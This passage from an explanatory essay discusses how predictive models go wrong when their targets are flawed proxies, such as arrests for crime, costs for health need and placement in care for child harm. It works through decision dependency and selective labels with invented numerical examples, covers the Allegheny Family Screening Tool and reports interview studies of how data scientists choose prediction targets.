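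If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood is likely to be arrested more often in future but to commit fewer offences, because heavier policing explains part of that person's record. A model trained on arrests will raise this person's risk score for living there when it should lower it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when a feature's association with the proxy has the opposite sign to its association with the true outcome, given the other features, leaving the feature out gives better predictions of the true outcome. But a developer who tests the feature on new arrests will see that it improves accuracy, and will keep it.

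### Why the health error was easier to expose

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests for the patients the software had scored. These measures have flaws, but higher spending on a patient doesn't make a blood test result look worse. Because several such measures all showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, flaws in the measures were unlikely to explain the difference.

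Most substitutes for arrest offer no such check, because convictions and returns to prison for new crimes normally follow an arrest. If courts convict 60 per cent of the people arrested in each group of the two-group example, the conviction rates are 3.6 and 6 per cent, and group B again looks 1.67 times as risky. The arrest and conviction rates contain the same error, so a researcher would be wrong to treat their agreement as confirmation that arrest is a good proxy. Coston and colleagues warn about this problem.

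The same weakness affects more formal tests. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes checking whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than it predicts something it shouldn't, such as race. This can catch a model that is mostly detecting race. But if every acceptable outcome in the records began with an arrest, a model could pass the test while still predicting police activity. Coston presents a criminal justice case partly to illustrate the method's limits.

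Some sources of crime data don't depend on arrests, but each has drawbacks. Victim surveys include unreported crimes, but they can't usually be matched to a particular defendant, and they don't cover offences without a victim. Researchers can ask people what crimes they have committed, though Fogliato and colleagues note that such studies have mainly followed young people in a few places. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, recommends placing more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as missing a court date or breaking parole conditions. Neither outcome shows whether someone committed another crime, but court attendance is a good measure for bail decisions because it is one of the things a judge has to predict. Parole violations seem less independent of policing, because an officer who checks more often will find more of them.

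The direction of the error is also harder to guess for arrests than for health costs. Poor access to care tends to reduce both spending and diagnoses, so researchers could be fairly sure whose needs the health score underestimated. Arrest records may overstate a group's drug offenses and understate its robberies, and the balance can vary between cities.

### Could a flawed proxy still be better than human judgement?

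Even a biased score might be better than the decisions people would make without it. *Man and machine* accepts that existing risk tools have some predictive power, and judges and doctors have biases too. Rejecting every imperfect proxy would also rule out almost every prediction about people.

The health study offers some support for this defence. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled, about 1.3 per cent of the sample, with groups of the same size chosen by a model alone.

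| How patients were chosen | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 3.3% | 19.2% |
| Highest predicted cost | 4.7% | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 7.6% | 29.2% |

Even the cost model would have selected sicker patients than actual enrolment did, though slightly fewer of them would have been Black. The doctors had been prompted by the original score, and enrolment also depended on matters such as where a patient lived, so this isn't a clean comparison of doctors and software. Cost still had some value as a proxy, but the better target would have selected sicker patients and a larger share of Black patients. Doing better than the doctors would therefore have been a poor reason to keep cost as the target.

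Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put COMPAS's accuracy at around 65 per cent, about the same as that of people with no expertise in criminal justice. This doesn't show how COMPAS would compare with judges. But it had no clear advantage over non-experts even when accuracy was measured by arrests, which should favour a tool built to predict them.

Comparing judges with a model only on how well they predict re-arrest would also be unfair to the judges. In the two-group example, a judge who correctly treated both groups as equally risky would do worse on that test than a model that followed the arrest rates. A judge's decision to detain someone also affects whether that person can be arrested at all.

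A better test would give the scores to randomly chosen courts and compare their outcomes with those of courts without them. *Man and machine* gives reasons to include missed court dates among the outcomes, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends studying the effect on crime rates. Victim surveys would be better than police figures for measuring crime if they were large enough to give estimates for each area. The comparison would also have to count how many people each court detained, since a court can reduce crime in the short run by detaining more people. If the courts with scores detained no more people than the others and their areas had less crime, that would be good evidence for using the score, even though its target was only arrest. A different target might still have done better, as it did in the hospital.

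## What if past decisions shaped the outcomes the model learns from?

A hospital that gives a patient extra nursing may prevent an expensive emergency. Its records will then show a patient who cost little, and a model trained on those records will learn that similar patients have low needs. The bills are accurate, and they might even be a fair guide to need among patients who got no extra help, but here past decisions changed the outcomes later recorded as data. Coston and colleagues count this problem, called decision dependency, among the threats to a model's validity, and they want developers to address such threats before fairness.

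### Why validity comes before fairness

In their view, a predictive model must meet at least three conditions to justify its use in a high-stakes decision. It must be valid, meaning that it predicts what its users think it predicts. It must respect the values of the people it affects, such as fairness and privacy. And it must keep working when people or policies change. They call validity a prerequisite for fairness, because it is hard to judge whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts.

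*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives an example about tutoring. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a class has 20 boys and 20 girls, and that 10 of each would fail an exam without a tutor. A model identifies those 20 pupils perfectly. The tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only the boys get it, and they all pass. Judged by the exam results, the model raised a false alarm about 10 of the 20 boys who passed and none of the 10 girls who passed. A common fairness test compares these rates and would find the model biased against boys. A developer who then evened out the rates might flag fewer of the boys who needed help.

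The paper also proves a general result about models that are equally fair to two groups when checked against recorded outcomes. Such a model is seldom equally fair when checked against what would have happened without help, because that requires conditions that seldom hold.

People can reject a model as intrusive without settling whether it is valid, even though nobody can show that it is fair without knowing what it predicts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) accepts that even a valid model may be one an agency shouldn't use, particularly in child welfare, where families worry about surveillance and the power of institutions.

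### Three places where data and purpose can part

Coston and colleagues group threats to validity by whether the mismatch is in the features (which they call attributes), the target or the population.

Some developers have tried to predict criminality from photographs of faces. This is a mismatch of attributes, because a person's face has no plausible connection to crime, and any correlation in the training photographs is probably a coincidence. A feature can be relevant without directly causing the outcome. For example, race helped to predict deaths from COVID-19, and one plausible reason is that it affects people's access to health care.

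A target can be too narrow. A child welfare agency wants to protect children from both immediate danger and long-term neglect. If its model predicts only one of these, it can do well in testing and still lead to worse decisions overall. A target is also mismatched when it uses costs to measure need or arrests to measure crime, or when past decisions shaped the outcomes the model learns from, which is called decision dependency.

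The people in the data can differ from the people the model is for. Kallus and Zhou used New York City's records of police stops to show that a model's errors can fall equally on different groups among the people police stopped, but unequally among all the city's residents.

Every project has at least one of the three, if only because the training data come from the past and the predictions concern the future. Coston and colleagues therefore focus on how large the mismatch is.

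### The risk if nobody investigates

American child welfare agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about abuse and neglect. For each call, a screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which opens an investigation, or to screen it out. Investigators may provide help that the family needs, which may make the child safer. The screener therefore wants to know how likely a bad outcome is without an investigation.

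Let $X$ stand for everything on record about a report when the call comes in, such as the allegation and the family's history. Let $T$ be 1 if the agency investigated and 0 if it didn't, and let $Y$ be 1 if the records later show a bad outcome and 0 otherwise. Each family also has two possible outcomes, $Y(1)$ with an investigation and $Y(0)$ without one, and only one of them ever happens. The symbol $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid X]$ means the average among families with the features $X$. The screener needs

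$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X],$$

the share of such families that would have a bad outcome if the agency left them alone. A model trained in the ordinary way on all the records estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X],$$

the share that had a bad outcome under past practice. If the agency investigated a proportion $p(X)$ of these families, the second quantity is a mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = p(X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid X, T=1] + \bigl(1-p(X)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X, T=0].$$

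An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Two groups contain 1,000 families each. Screeners have long recognised group A as high-risk and have investigated most of its families, but few of those in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 800 | 100 |
| Bad outcomes among these | 80 (10%) | 15 (15%) |
| Not investigated | 200 | 900 |
| Bad outcomes among these | 80 (40%) | 180 (20%) |
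| All recorded bad outcomes | 160 (16%) | 195 (19.5%) |

A model trained on all the records will rate group A as lower risk than group B. But without an investigation, group A's risk is 40 per cent, twice that of group B, assuming that the investigated families in each group would have done as badly as the uninvestigated ones if left alone. Group A looks safe because the agency has been helping it. If the agency relied on the model and stopped investigating group A, bad outcomes there would rise from 160 to 400.

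Testing the model on held-out records would not reveal the mistake. The table below gives the average squared error for two sets of predictions, measured first against the recorded outcomes and then against the outcomes that would have occurred without any investigations.

| Predicted risk for A and B | Error against the records | Error against outcomes without investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 16% and 19.5% | 0.1457 | 0.2288 |
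| 40% and 20% | 0.1745 | 0.2000 |

The first set does better when judged against the records but worse on the screener's question. In practice, a developer can calculate only the middle column. Coston, Mishler and colleagues found the same reversal in simulated data, where they knew both possible outcomes for every case.

### Two ways to repair the estimate

One repair is to train the model only on families that nobody investigated:

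$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, T=0].$$

In the example, this gives the right answers of 40 and 20 per cent straight away.

The other repair is to give each uninvestigated family a weight, so that it also stands in for similar families that the agency did investigate. The weight is 1 divided by the proportion of such families left uninvestigated, and investigated families get a weight of zero:

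$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[wY \mid X], \qquad w = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1-p(X)} & \text{if } T=0,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } T=1.\end{cases}$$

The agency left a fifth of group A uninvestigated, so each of those 200 families counts five times. Their 80 bad outcomes become 400 out of 1,000, or 40 per cent. In group B, each uninvestigated family counts 1.11 times, so their 180 bad outcomes become 200.

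Both methods give the same answer for each group, but the weights are useful for estimating the rate across all families. Of the 1,100 uninvestigated families, 260 (about 24 per cent) had a bad outcome. This underestimates the rate for all 2,000 families, because most of the 1,100 come from the safer group. The weighted estimate is $(400+200)/2{,}000 = 30$ per cent, which is correct. The same imbalance can distort a test of a model's accuracy that uses only uninvestigated families.

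For such tests, Coston, Mishler and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Suppose a model trained on uninvestigated families wrongly puts group A's risk at 30 per cent. Among the 200 uninvestigated families, its predictions are too low by 10 percentage points on average, so there were 20 more bad outcomes than it predicted. Weighted by five, these represent 100 out of 1,000 families, or 10 percentage points, and adding them to the prediction gives $30 + 10 = 40$ per cent. If the predictions had been right and the weights wrong, the average correction would have been about zero. Statisticians call the combined estimate "doubly robust" because it is sound as long as either the predictions or the weights are right.

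Two assumptions lie behind all of this. There must be no unrecorded cause of both the decision and the outcome. If screeners left some families alone because the caller sounded relaxed, and nobody wrote that down, those families are a poor guide to the rest. And the records must contain some uninvestigated cases of every kind for which the agency wants predictions. (The formulas also assume that investigating one family doesn't affect another family's outcome. Coston, Mishler and colleagues avoid one obvious violation by treating all the children in a family as having received the same decision.)

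### What happened with real calls

Coston, Mishler and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They counted another report about the child within six months as the bad outcome. Placement in care would not have worked, because the records show it only for families who were investigated, so it can't be used to estimate the risk without an investigation. They trained one model on all the calls and another on only the calls that screeners had not sent for investigation.

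Screeners were investigating about half of all calls. At that rate, the model trained on all the records would have screened out nearly half of the children later placed in care, and the model trained on uninvestigated calls would have screened out 27 per cent. The researchers also measured how often each model gave a child later placed in care a higher score than a child who stayed at home. The rate was 48 per cent for the first model and 62 per cent for the second, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

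This supports the repair only indirectly. Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the comparison depends on social workers having placed the children most at risk. The 62 per cent figure is also modest. Still, the ordinary model did slightly worse than guessing at finding the children whom professionals judged to be in most danger, as one would expect if it had learned to treat cases where help succeeded as low risk.

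### When the assumptions fail

No test on the records can show that they contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Coston, Mishler and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume they do in Allegheny County, because the data include most of what screeners look at. If one of those influences is recorded in old case files but won't be available during a call, developers can estimate each past family's risk from the full files, then train a model to predict that estimate from the information a screener will have.

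Where the fact was never recorded, Coston and colleagues suggest calculating a range instead of a single number. If we know nothing about how the 800 investigated families in group A would have fared without help, then it's possible that none of them would have had a bad outcome, or that all of them would. The group's risk without investigation therefore lies between 8 and 88 per cent. For group B, where only 100 families are in doubt, it lies between 18 and 28 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which group is at greater risk.

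A sensitivity model narrows the ranges by limiting how much the unrecorded facts could matter. Suppose that, without investigation, the investigated families' risk would have been between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the uninvestigated families in the same group. Group A's risk is then between 24 and 56 per cent and group B's between 19 and 21 per cent, so A is still at greater risk. The limit is a judgement, but other people can challenge it, and a developer can report how much the unrecorded facts would have to matter to change the ranking.

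Chance sometimes provides better evidence, as when each call goes to whichever screener is free, so that strict and lenient screeners receive similar families. The lenient screeners leave alone some families that the strict ones would have investigated, and the difference in later outcomes shows how these borderline families fare. Economists call the choice of screener an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only through the decision. This method can help compare a model with current practice, but it provides little evidence about families that every screener would investigate.

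That last group is also a problem for the second assumption. If the law requires an investigation, as it does in Pennsylvania for allegations of abuse or severe neglect, the records contain no uninvestigated cases, and weighting can't supply them. Coston, Mishler and colleagues leave out cases where the decision is nearly certain, arguing that nobody needs a prediction to make it. I find that convincing where the law fixes the decision, but less so where screeners investigate every family of a certain kind out of habit, since a prediction might have shown that the habit was a mistake.

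### Loans and bail

With the hotline, every family has some recorded outcome, although the decisions about them differed. In other fields, one of the possible decisions leaves no outcome to record. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants are arrested again before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

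Suppose 1,000 people on low incomes apply for a loan. A loan officer talks to each of them, approves the 200 who seem most dependable, and keeps no notes of the conversations. Of those 200, 10 per cent default. If 30 per cent of the other 800 would have defaulted, the rate for the whole group would be 26 per cent. A model trained only on the approved borrowers' incomes and repayments will predict a 10 per cent default rate for everybody on a low income. It will also pass its test, because the test uses approved borrowers too. If the bank then replaces the loan officer with the model, it will lend to many people whom the officer would have turned down for good reason.

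In court, judges see how defendants behave and who has come to support them. If judges release only the more promising defendants with long records, a model trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk posed by the ones who were jailed.

The mistake can also hide unfairness. Coston and colleagues cite lending research in which the gaps in predictions between groups were notably larger among all applicants than among approved borrowers. Banks have application forms from the people they rejected. If the forms contain everything that affected both approval and repayment, a bank can give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants, as with the uninvestigated families. Otherwise, it could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. The bank would lose some money on bad loans, but it would get repayment records that reweighting can't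 supply. A court would find this harder, because it would have to release a random sample of the people it would normally detain.

### What the Allegheny tool predicts

Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on its hotline since August 2016. The county must investigate the most serious allegations, so the tool can change the decision only for the other reports, which were 11,751 of the 15,768 received in 2017. It uses county records, such as earlier reports and time in jail, to give each child a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees a single result for the whole household, based on the highest-scoring child.

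According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the first version of the tool predicted each child's risk of placement in care within two years if the county investigated, and the risk of a new report within two years if it didn't. Since late 2018 the tool has predicted only placement. The county found that new reports were less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect, and that high scores often didn't match the calls screeners thought worth investigating. It also expected the target to overrepresent Black children, because racial imbalance is greatest at the reporting stage. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) later wrote that the model for new reports "lacked face validity".

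These are good reasons, but the county dropped the prediction of what happens without an investigation, which is the case that matters to the screener. A court will rarely remove a child from a family that nobody has investigated, so the placement labels are selective, and the prediction the county kept is closer to $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid X]$, the expected outcome with an investigation. That prediction uses a stronger measure of harm than the one the county dropped, but it estimates harm under the opposite decision.

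This is defensible because a child whom a judge would remove after an investigation is probably in danger already, so a high score is a sensible reason to investigate. But scores can be too low for families whom an investigation would help. If a caseworker's support keeps a child safely at home, the record shows no placement, and similar families will get lower scores although they have much to gain from a visit.

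### Is placement in care a reasonable proxy for harm?

The best evidence for the target is still the hospital study by Vaithianathan and colleagues. It linked Allegheny County's hotline records for 47,305 children to records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh, and compared children whose placement scores were in the top 5 per cent with those in the bottom half.

| Hospital visits or stays per 100 children | Highest 5% of scores | Lowest 50% of scores |
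|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Self-harm or suicide | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The score was unrelated to hospital treatment for cancer, which makes it less likely that high-scoring children appear more often in hospital records for every kind of illness. Poverty remains a possible explanation, since it might not affect childhood cancer. The tenfold difference in injuries from abuse is harder to dismiss, although doctors may be quicker to suspect abuse in poor families. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the tool.

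Critics still object to a target that is itself an official decision. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) compares removal with arrest, since an agency can remove a child who has not been maltreated. The county replies that a judge decides on placement and that lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the child welfare system. This arrangement helps protect against a single caseworker's prejudice. But the judge hears only about families that the agency chose to investigate, and much of the evidence comes from that investigation.

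The tool can also affect its own future labels. High scores lead to more investigations, which lead to more opportunities for removal. The county limits this by hiding the score from investigators and caseworkers. The score therefore can't directly influence what they conclude about a family, but it still influences which families they visit.

Another objection is that the tool wrongly treats poverty as a sign of danger. Virginia Eubanks made this case in *Automating Inequality*. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) summarises the book as arguing that such tools "oversample the poor". The county's data includes therapy and drug treatment that families get through public services, but not treatment they pay for privately. The ACLU's audit *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) found that 97 per cent of households with a Black member and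 80 per cent of other households had at least one marker of past eligibility for public benefits. The first version of the tool used such markers. The second left them out, but the county said this was because the data no longer matched the older records.

The audit also found people who were identical on every feature except that the alleged perpetrator in one case had used public mental health or addiction services. That difference raised the score by as much as three points. According to HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group that worked on the investigation, the US Department of Justice shared the ACLU's concern that the tool would keep flagging parents with disabilities. Retraining the model without the mental health and addiction features, or without juvenile probation records, hardly changed how well it predicted removal.

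That is a strong argument for dropping the features, since they burden families and barely improve accuracy. But dropping them wouldn't settle the objection about poverty. If poor families are more likely to lose their children than other families who treat their children the same way, the labels are biased, and a model can learn that bias from the remaining features.

### Smaller racial gaps, and a tool still in use

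Much of the official evidence about the tool concerns race. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that it narrowed the gap between Black and white children. Among the highest-risk reports, the difference in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the three authors helped build the tool. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues that seems to conflict with this finding. In that study, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap in investigation rates, and the workers' judgement reduced it to 9 per cent.

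The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made before it existed, while Cheng and colleagues compared what screeners did with what the tool alone would have done. Screeners who use the score but sometimes overrule it could do better on this measure than either screeners without the score or the tool alone.

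Neither study shows that the tool finds the children most at risk of harm. Pandey and Saxena read the county's official documents and found that the reviews covered accuracy and racial gaps but not whether poverty should count as a sign of maltreatment. The ethics reviewers the county hired found it hard to think of an ethical objection to using the most accurate instrument, but that reasoning holds only if the target is a good measure of harm.

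By April 2024 the county showed a "high-risk" label instead of a number when the score was 18 or more and a child under 16 lived in the household. The software then defaulted to an investigation, though supervisors could overrule it and regularly did. The county was also considering showing separate scores for different outcomes, which could again give screeners some idea of what might happen if they left a family alone.

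According to Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the tool was still in use in October 2026. The page describes the score as "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years", but the county's more technical documents describe it as the likelihood of placement in care. A screener who had read only the web page would have no reason to suspect a difference.

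## How do data scientists weigh validity against everything else?

Allegheny County stopped predicting new reports partly because the scores looked wrong to screeners, but it kept predicting placements, although that target also had faults. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists about how they make such choices in ordinary projects. The interviewees cared whether a target measured the right thing, but several were more willing to compromise on that than on accuracy.

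### Fifteen interviews

One of the researchers interviewed eight data scientists from education and seven from healthcare over Zoom between September and December 2023. For the first 30 to 40 minutes, each participant described a past project and answered questions such as how they knew their team had picked the "right" target.

Participants then worked through a hypothetical task. The healthcare group had to help an emergency department find patients with high "medical acuity". They could predict hospital admission, a return visit within three days, death in hospital, a twelve-hour stay or a move to intensive care. The education group had to find high school pupils who were "academically at-risk". They could predict dropping out, low final-year grades, a suspension or expulsion, or course completion. Participants first compared the outcomes knowing only how common each was. The interviewer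 then showed them how well models predicted each outcome and asked them to compare the outcomes again.

That second look could have shown how often a good accuracy figure changes somebody's mind. But the paper doesn't give a count, and the researchers revised the materials between interviews, so the answers would be hard to compare. Most of the evidence comes from stories about past projects, which nobody checked against code or records. When asked how they knew a target was right, people may also have given a tidier answer than they had at the time. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and many of the best examples come from very experienced people. The clinicians and teachers who worked with them might have told the stories differently.

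### Starting from the data

In the textbook order, a researcher who wants to measure mathematical proficiency defines it, designs a test and then collects pupils' answers, but the interviewees mostly began with records collected for another purpose. Guerdan and colleagues call this way of working "bricolage", the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things out of whatever is at hand. The data scientist tries a target, looks at the result, changes something and looks again.

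They found that data scientists try to satisfy five criteria in this way. Validity is one of them, and each of the other four competes with it in the examples below.

| Criterion | Question | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the target capture the intended idea? | |
| Predictive performance | Can a model predict it well? | Predicting kidney problems because heart problems were too hard to predict |
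| Simplicity | Can the team explain it and keep it running? | Dropping an essay-scoring model with several targets because it made the code "flakier" |
| Portability | Will it work in other places? | Using coarse records of animals' health so that a model could work across veterinary clinics |
| Resources | What will it cost to build and maintain? | Making do with few test scores because more testing would take up lesson time |

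Guerdan and colleagues admire the ingenuity this produces, and argue that researchers should support it instead of enforcing the textbook order. Their own evidence is more mixed. One participant, who worked on an online tutoring platform, said that with a "magical oracle" to supply any data they liked, the team would have collected a full set of test results. Guerdan and colleagues take this to show that scarcity led to a creative solution, but it also suggests that the participant would have preferred the textbook method.

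### Five ways to change a target

Reusing a formulation from an earlier project is called piggybacking. One participant, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Piggybacking saves time and makes results comparable, but it carries over any mistakes in the earlier formulation.

The head of a data science team at a large education company discovered this with an essay scorer. The tool marked essays from one to six, and the team judged it by quadratic weighted kappa, the most prominent measure in the literature, which compares the model's marks with human ones. The most accurate model by kappa gave twos, threes, fours and fives, but never a six. Some students submitted an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a six.

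The paper doesn't explain why this happened, but the measure's penalty, which grows with the square of the error, is a likely reason. Suppose human markers would give a certain essay a six with 60 per cent probability, and a five or a four with 20 per cent each. The expected penalties are

$$\text{for a six: } 0.2\times 1^2 + 0.2\times 2^2 = 1.0, \qquad \text{for a five: } 0.6\times 1^2 + 0.2\times 1^2 = 0.8.$$

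Five is the safer mark, although six is three times as likely to be right. This calculation leaves out the full measure's adjustment for chance agreement. The team switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a perfect score. It had borrowed its earlier way of judging the model, so a team can import a problem even when it keeps its own target.

Composing means building one target out of several outcomes. A participant who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students reasoned that test scores show what a student knows, and that grades below the level those scores predict suggest a lack of effort. In symbols,

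$$\text{work ethic} = \text{actual grades} - \text{grades predicted from test scores}.$$

While teaching a first-year class, this participant found that students with low scores were more willing to copy homework. The scores also matched later retention and graduation. That match is evidence, but illness or a night job could also lower a student's grades and make dropping out more likely. The copying is better evidence, though it comes from one teacher's class.

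Another participant tried to combine several signs of student "engagement" into one measure, but engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it showed that their new features hadn't helped. The participant went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data", while accepting that the combined measure was more valid.

Swapping replaces one outcome with another, as when CarCorp replaced dealers' decisions with credit scores. A participant predicting complications of diabetes gave up on heart disease because it was hard to predict, and chose kidney function instead. The features included kidney biomarkers closely related to how the new outcome was defined, so some of the improved accuracy may have been circular. The participant tolerated this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but said they would worry more about it if the model were used in a clinic.

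In bridging, the team predicts an outcome that is easy to obtain and checks it against a better one that is rarely available. The tutoring platform wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped struggling readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team built a model that estimated reading ability from how students worked through an early lesson, and compared its estimates with the test scores they did have. They then used the model to identify weak readers at all schools, and found that the rewritten lessons helped them a lot. Of the five strategies, only this one includes an outside check, though it still relies on the schools with test scores being similar to the rest.

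Refining means adjusting the definition of an outcome. A participant working on pet health had to decide which records counted as diabetes in a dog, and vets couldn't state a rule. Each round of refining meant finding animals that the current rule got wrong, adding a condition (a white blood cell count, for example) and trying again. This took 20 to 30 rounds. The participant stopped when the rule covered the main aspects of a disease, and accepted that about 10 per cent of cases would be wrong.

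One participant had a model that accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease, and the organisation was keen to use it on all patients in a general clinic. But the model was trained on selective labels, because doctors had ordered the tests only for people who already seemed ill. The participant saw no way to fix this and stopped the project, and only later came across case-control methods from biostatistics, which might have rescued it. Unlike most of the other problems in the interviews, this one didn't show up in the model's results or in users' reactions. It came to light because one person had an interest in biostatistics.

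### A fixed bar for accuracy and a movable one for validity

Several participants wouldn't go ahead with a project unless a model reached a set level of accuracy. For one of them, who had also devised the measure of work ethic, the minimum was 0.7 on a scale called AU-ROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The comparison between Allegheny children later placed in care and those who stayed at home used the same scale, which gives the probability that a model scores a case with the outcome above one without it:

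$$\text{AU-ROC} = P\bigl(f(x_i) > f(x_j) \mid y_i = 1,\; y_j = 0\bigr).$$

A model at 0.7 ranks three pairs in ten the wrong way round, ignoring ties.

Nobody in the study described a comparable minimum for validity. Participants relaxed their standards when the alternative was a more complicated or expensive model, or when they judged that little was at stake. Guerdan and colleagues think participants held to accuracy more rigidly because it is a single number, whereas validity requires judging several kinds of evidence.

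An example with invented figures shows the downside this can have. A team has two candidate targets and requires predictions to correlate with the labels at 0.5 or more.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predictions with the label | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of the label with the construct | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of predictions with the construct | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The last row is the product of the two above it, under the same assumptions as for CarCorp's chain of proxies. By following the rule, the team keeps A and rejects B, although B's predictions are the better guide to what the team wanted to know. In practice the team can calculate only the first row.

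It can be reasonable to accept a rougher measure when less depends on it. The tutoring participant said they would have been stricter about a model for university admissions. But the person judging the stakes is usually the one who needs the project to work, and the students or patients aren't consulted. The accuracy measure did take lower priority in the essay scorer's case, but there the students could see that nobody ever got a six.

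Guerdan and colleagues call the gradual loosening of one criterion to satisfy another "standard erosion". They reject the proposal that teams should commit to a formulation before training any model, comparing it to blindfolding the person doing the work. They suggest instead that teams set a minimum for each criterion at the start, such as how closely an essay scorer must agree with expert markers. Such minimums would have been useful at CarCorp, where the target kept changing. But a minimum for validity has to be specific enough that a formulation can fail to meet it, and agreement with markers only helps if the markers are judging the right thing.

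### When measuring is called predicting

Data scientists usually call it prediction when a model scores the "authenticity" of a student's essay, even though the essay already exists and nothing is being forecast. In *AI Operationalism*, Mussgnug examines a similar case, the use of machine learning to "predict" poverty, and argues that naivety alone doesn't explain researchers' habit of equating a concept with one measure of it.

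In an earlier article, Mussgnug called the underlying practice "predictive reframing". Economists need to know how poor a region is now, but surveys are slow and expensive. Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues therefore trained a model on Rwandan mobile phone records to predict a wealth index, which they had built from survey questions such as whether people owned a refrigerator or a bicycle. Once the task is to predict the index, a developer can test the model against the index and leave others to check whether the index captures poverty.

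Mussgnug would rather treat such a model as a measuring instrument. A watchmaker may set a watch by an atomic clock, but the watch tells the time and doesn't "predict the atomic clock". On this view, when the model and the survey disagree, the model isn't necessarily wrong. If the survey questions suit a region badly (few people there want a bicycle, say), phone records might give the better estimate. Part of the developer's job would then be to look for other evidence of which was right.

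The interviews partly support this. Guerdan and colleagues found that many of the participants' prediction tasks were really measurement problems, and that participants relied heavily on accuracy when judging them. Contrary to Mussgnug's account, participants did think about validity, usually without using the technical terms. One participant, asked about length of stay as a sign of how ill a patient is, pointed out that people also wait longer when a department is crowded or understaffed. The head of the essay-scoring team printed out essays and asked former teachers why each had received its mark. Another participant compared the share of patients who had a disease according to the diagnostic codes with the share known to have it.

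These checks count against the idea that calling a task "prediction" stops people from thinking about measurement. But the checks may not have been adequate, and the interviewer had asked directly about the choice of target. Mussgnug's evidence comes mainly from published articles, and a developer who worries about a target in private may publish only the model's accuracy.

### How typical was CarCorp?

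Other fieldwork suggests that clients' goals often change once a data scientist gets involved. Kross and Guo (2021), in *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, interviewed ten data scientists in industry and academia who did analysis for clients. Some joined at the start of a project, while others joined when the client already had a dataset or technique in mind, wanted one particular number, or had tried the analysis and failed. The data scientists then questioned the client's assumptions to find out what the problem was. They reported that clients called their technical work "magic", the same word that CarCorp's business analyst used for his colleagues' expectations.

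This supports the part of the CarCorp account about people but provides little evidence about targets, because Kross and Guo deliberately studied analysts who help managers make decisions and left out those who mainly build predictive models.

Michael Muller and colleagues, whose work Guerdan and colleagues summarise, interviewed fifteen data scientists about creating labels. Some teams wrote down their rules before labelling began, others revised the rules as they went, and others improvised. So some teams do follow the textbook order, at least when they make their own labels. Improvisation may be more common in projects like CarCorp's because those teams must use existing labels.

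*Tempo* reviews two further cases with different difficulties. In the two-year study of hiring by Elmira van den Broek and colleagues, the developers meant to give the data priority over the recruiters' ideas about good candidates. The recruiters objected that a model that left out the qualities they wanted in future staff might repeat past hiring patterns, so the team added features the recruiters chose. Hiring managers still rarely followed the model's suggestions. In the other case, a hospital's first warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, mostly flagged patients whom staff were already watching or treating. Its successor predicted sepsis earlier, but clinicians liked it less. Patients often looked stable when the alert came, and staff had no agreed response to it.

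The sepsis tools suggest that it also matters whether a prediction tells its user something new that they can act on, which the five criteria don't list separately. A target can be valid and easy to predict and still fail on this. These studies don't show how often any of this happens. *Tempo*'s developers found only four detailed accounts of how a predictive task had changed, including CarCorp's, and suspect that teams have little reason to publish formulations that didn't work.

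### Tools for choosing a target together

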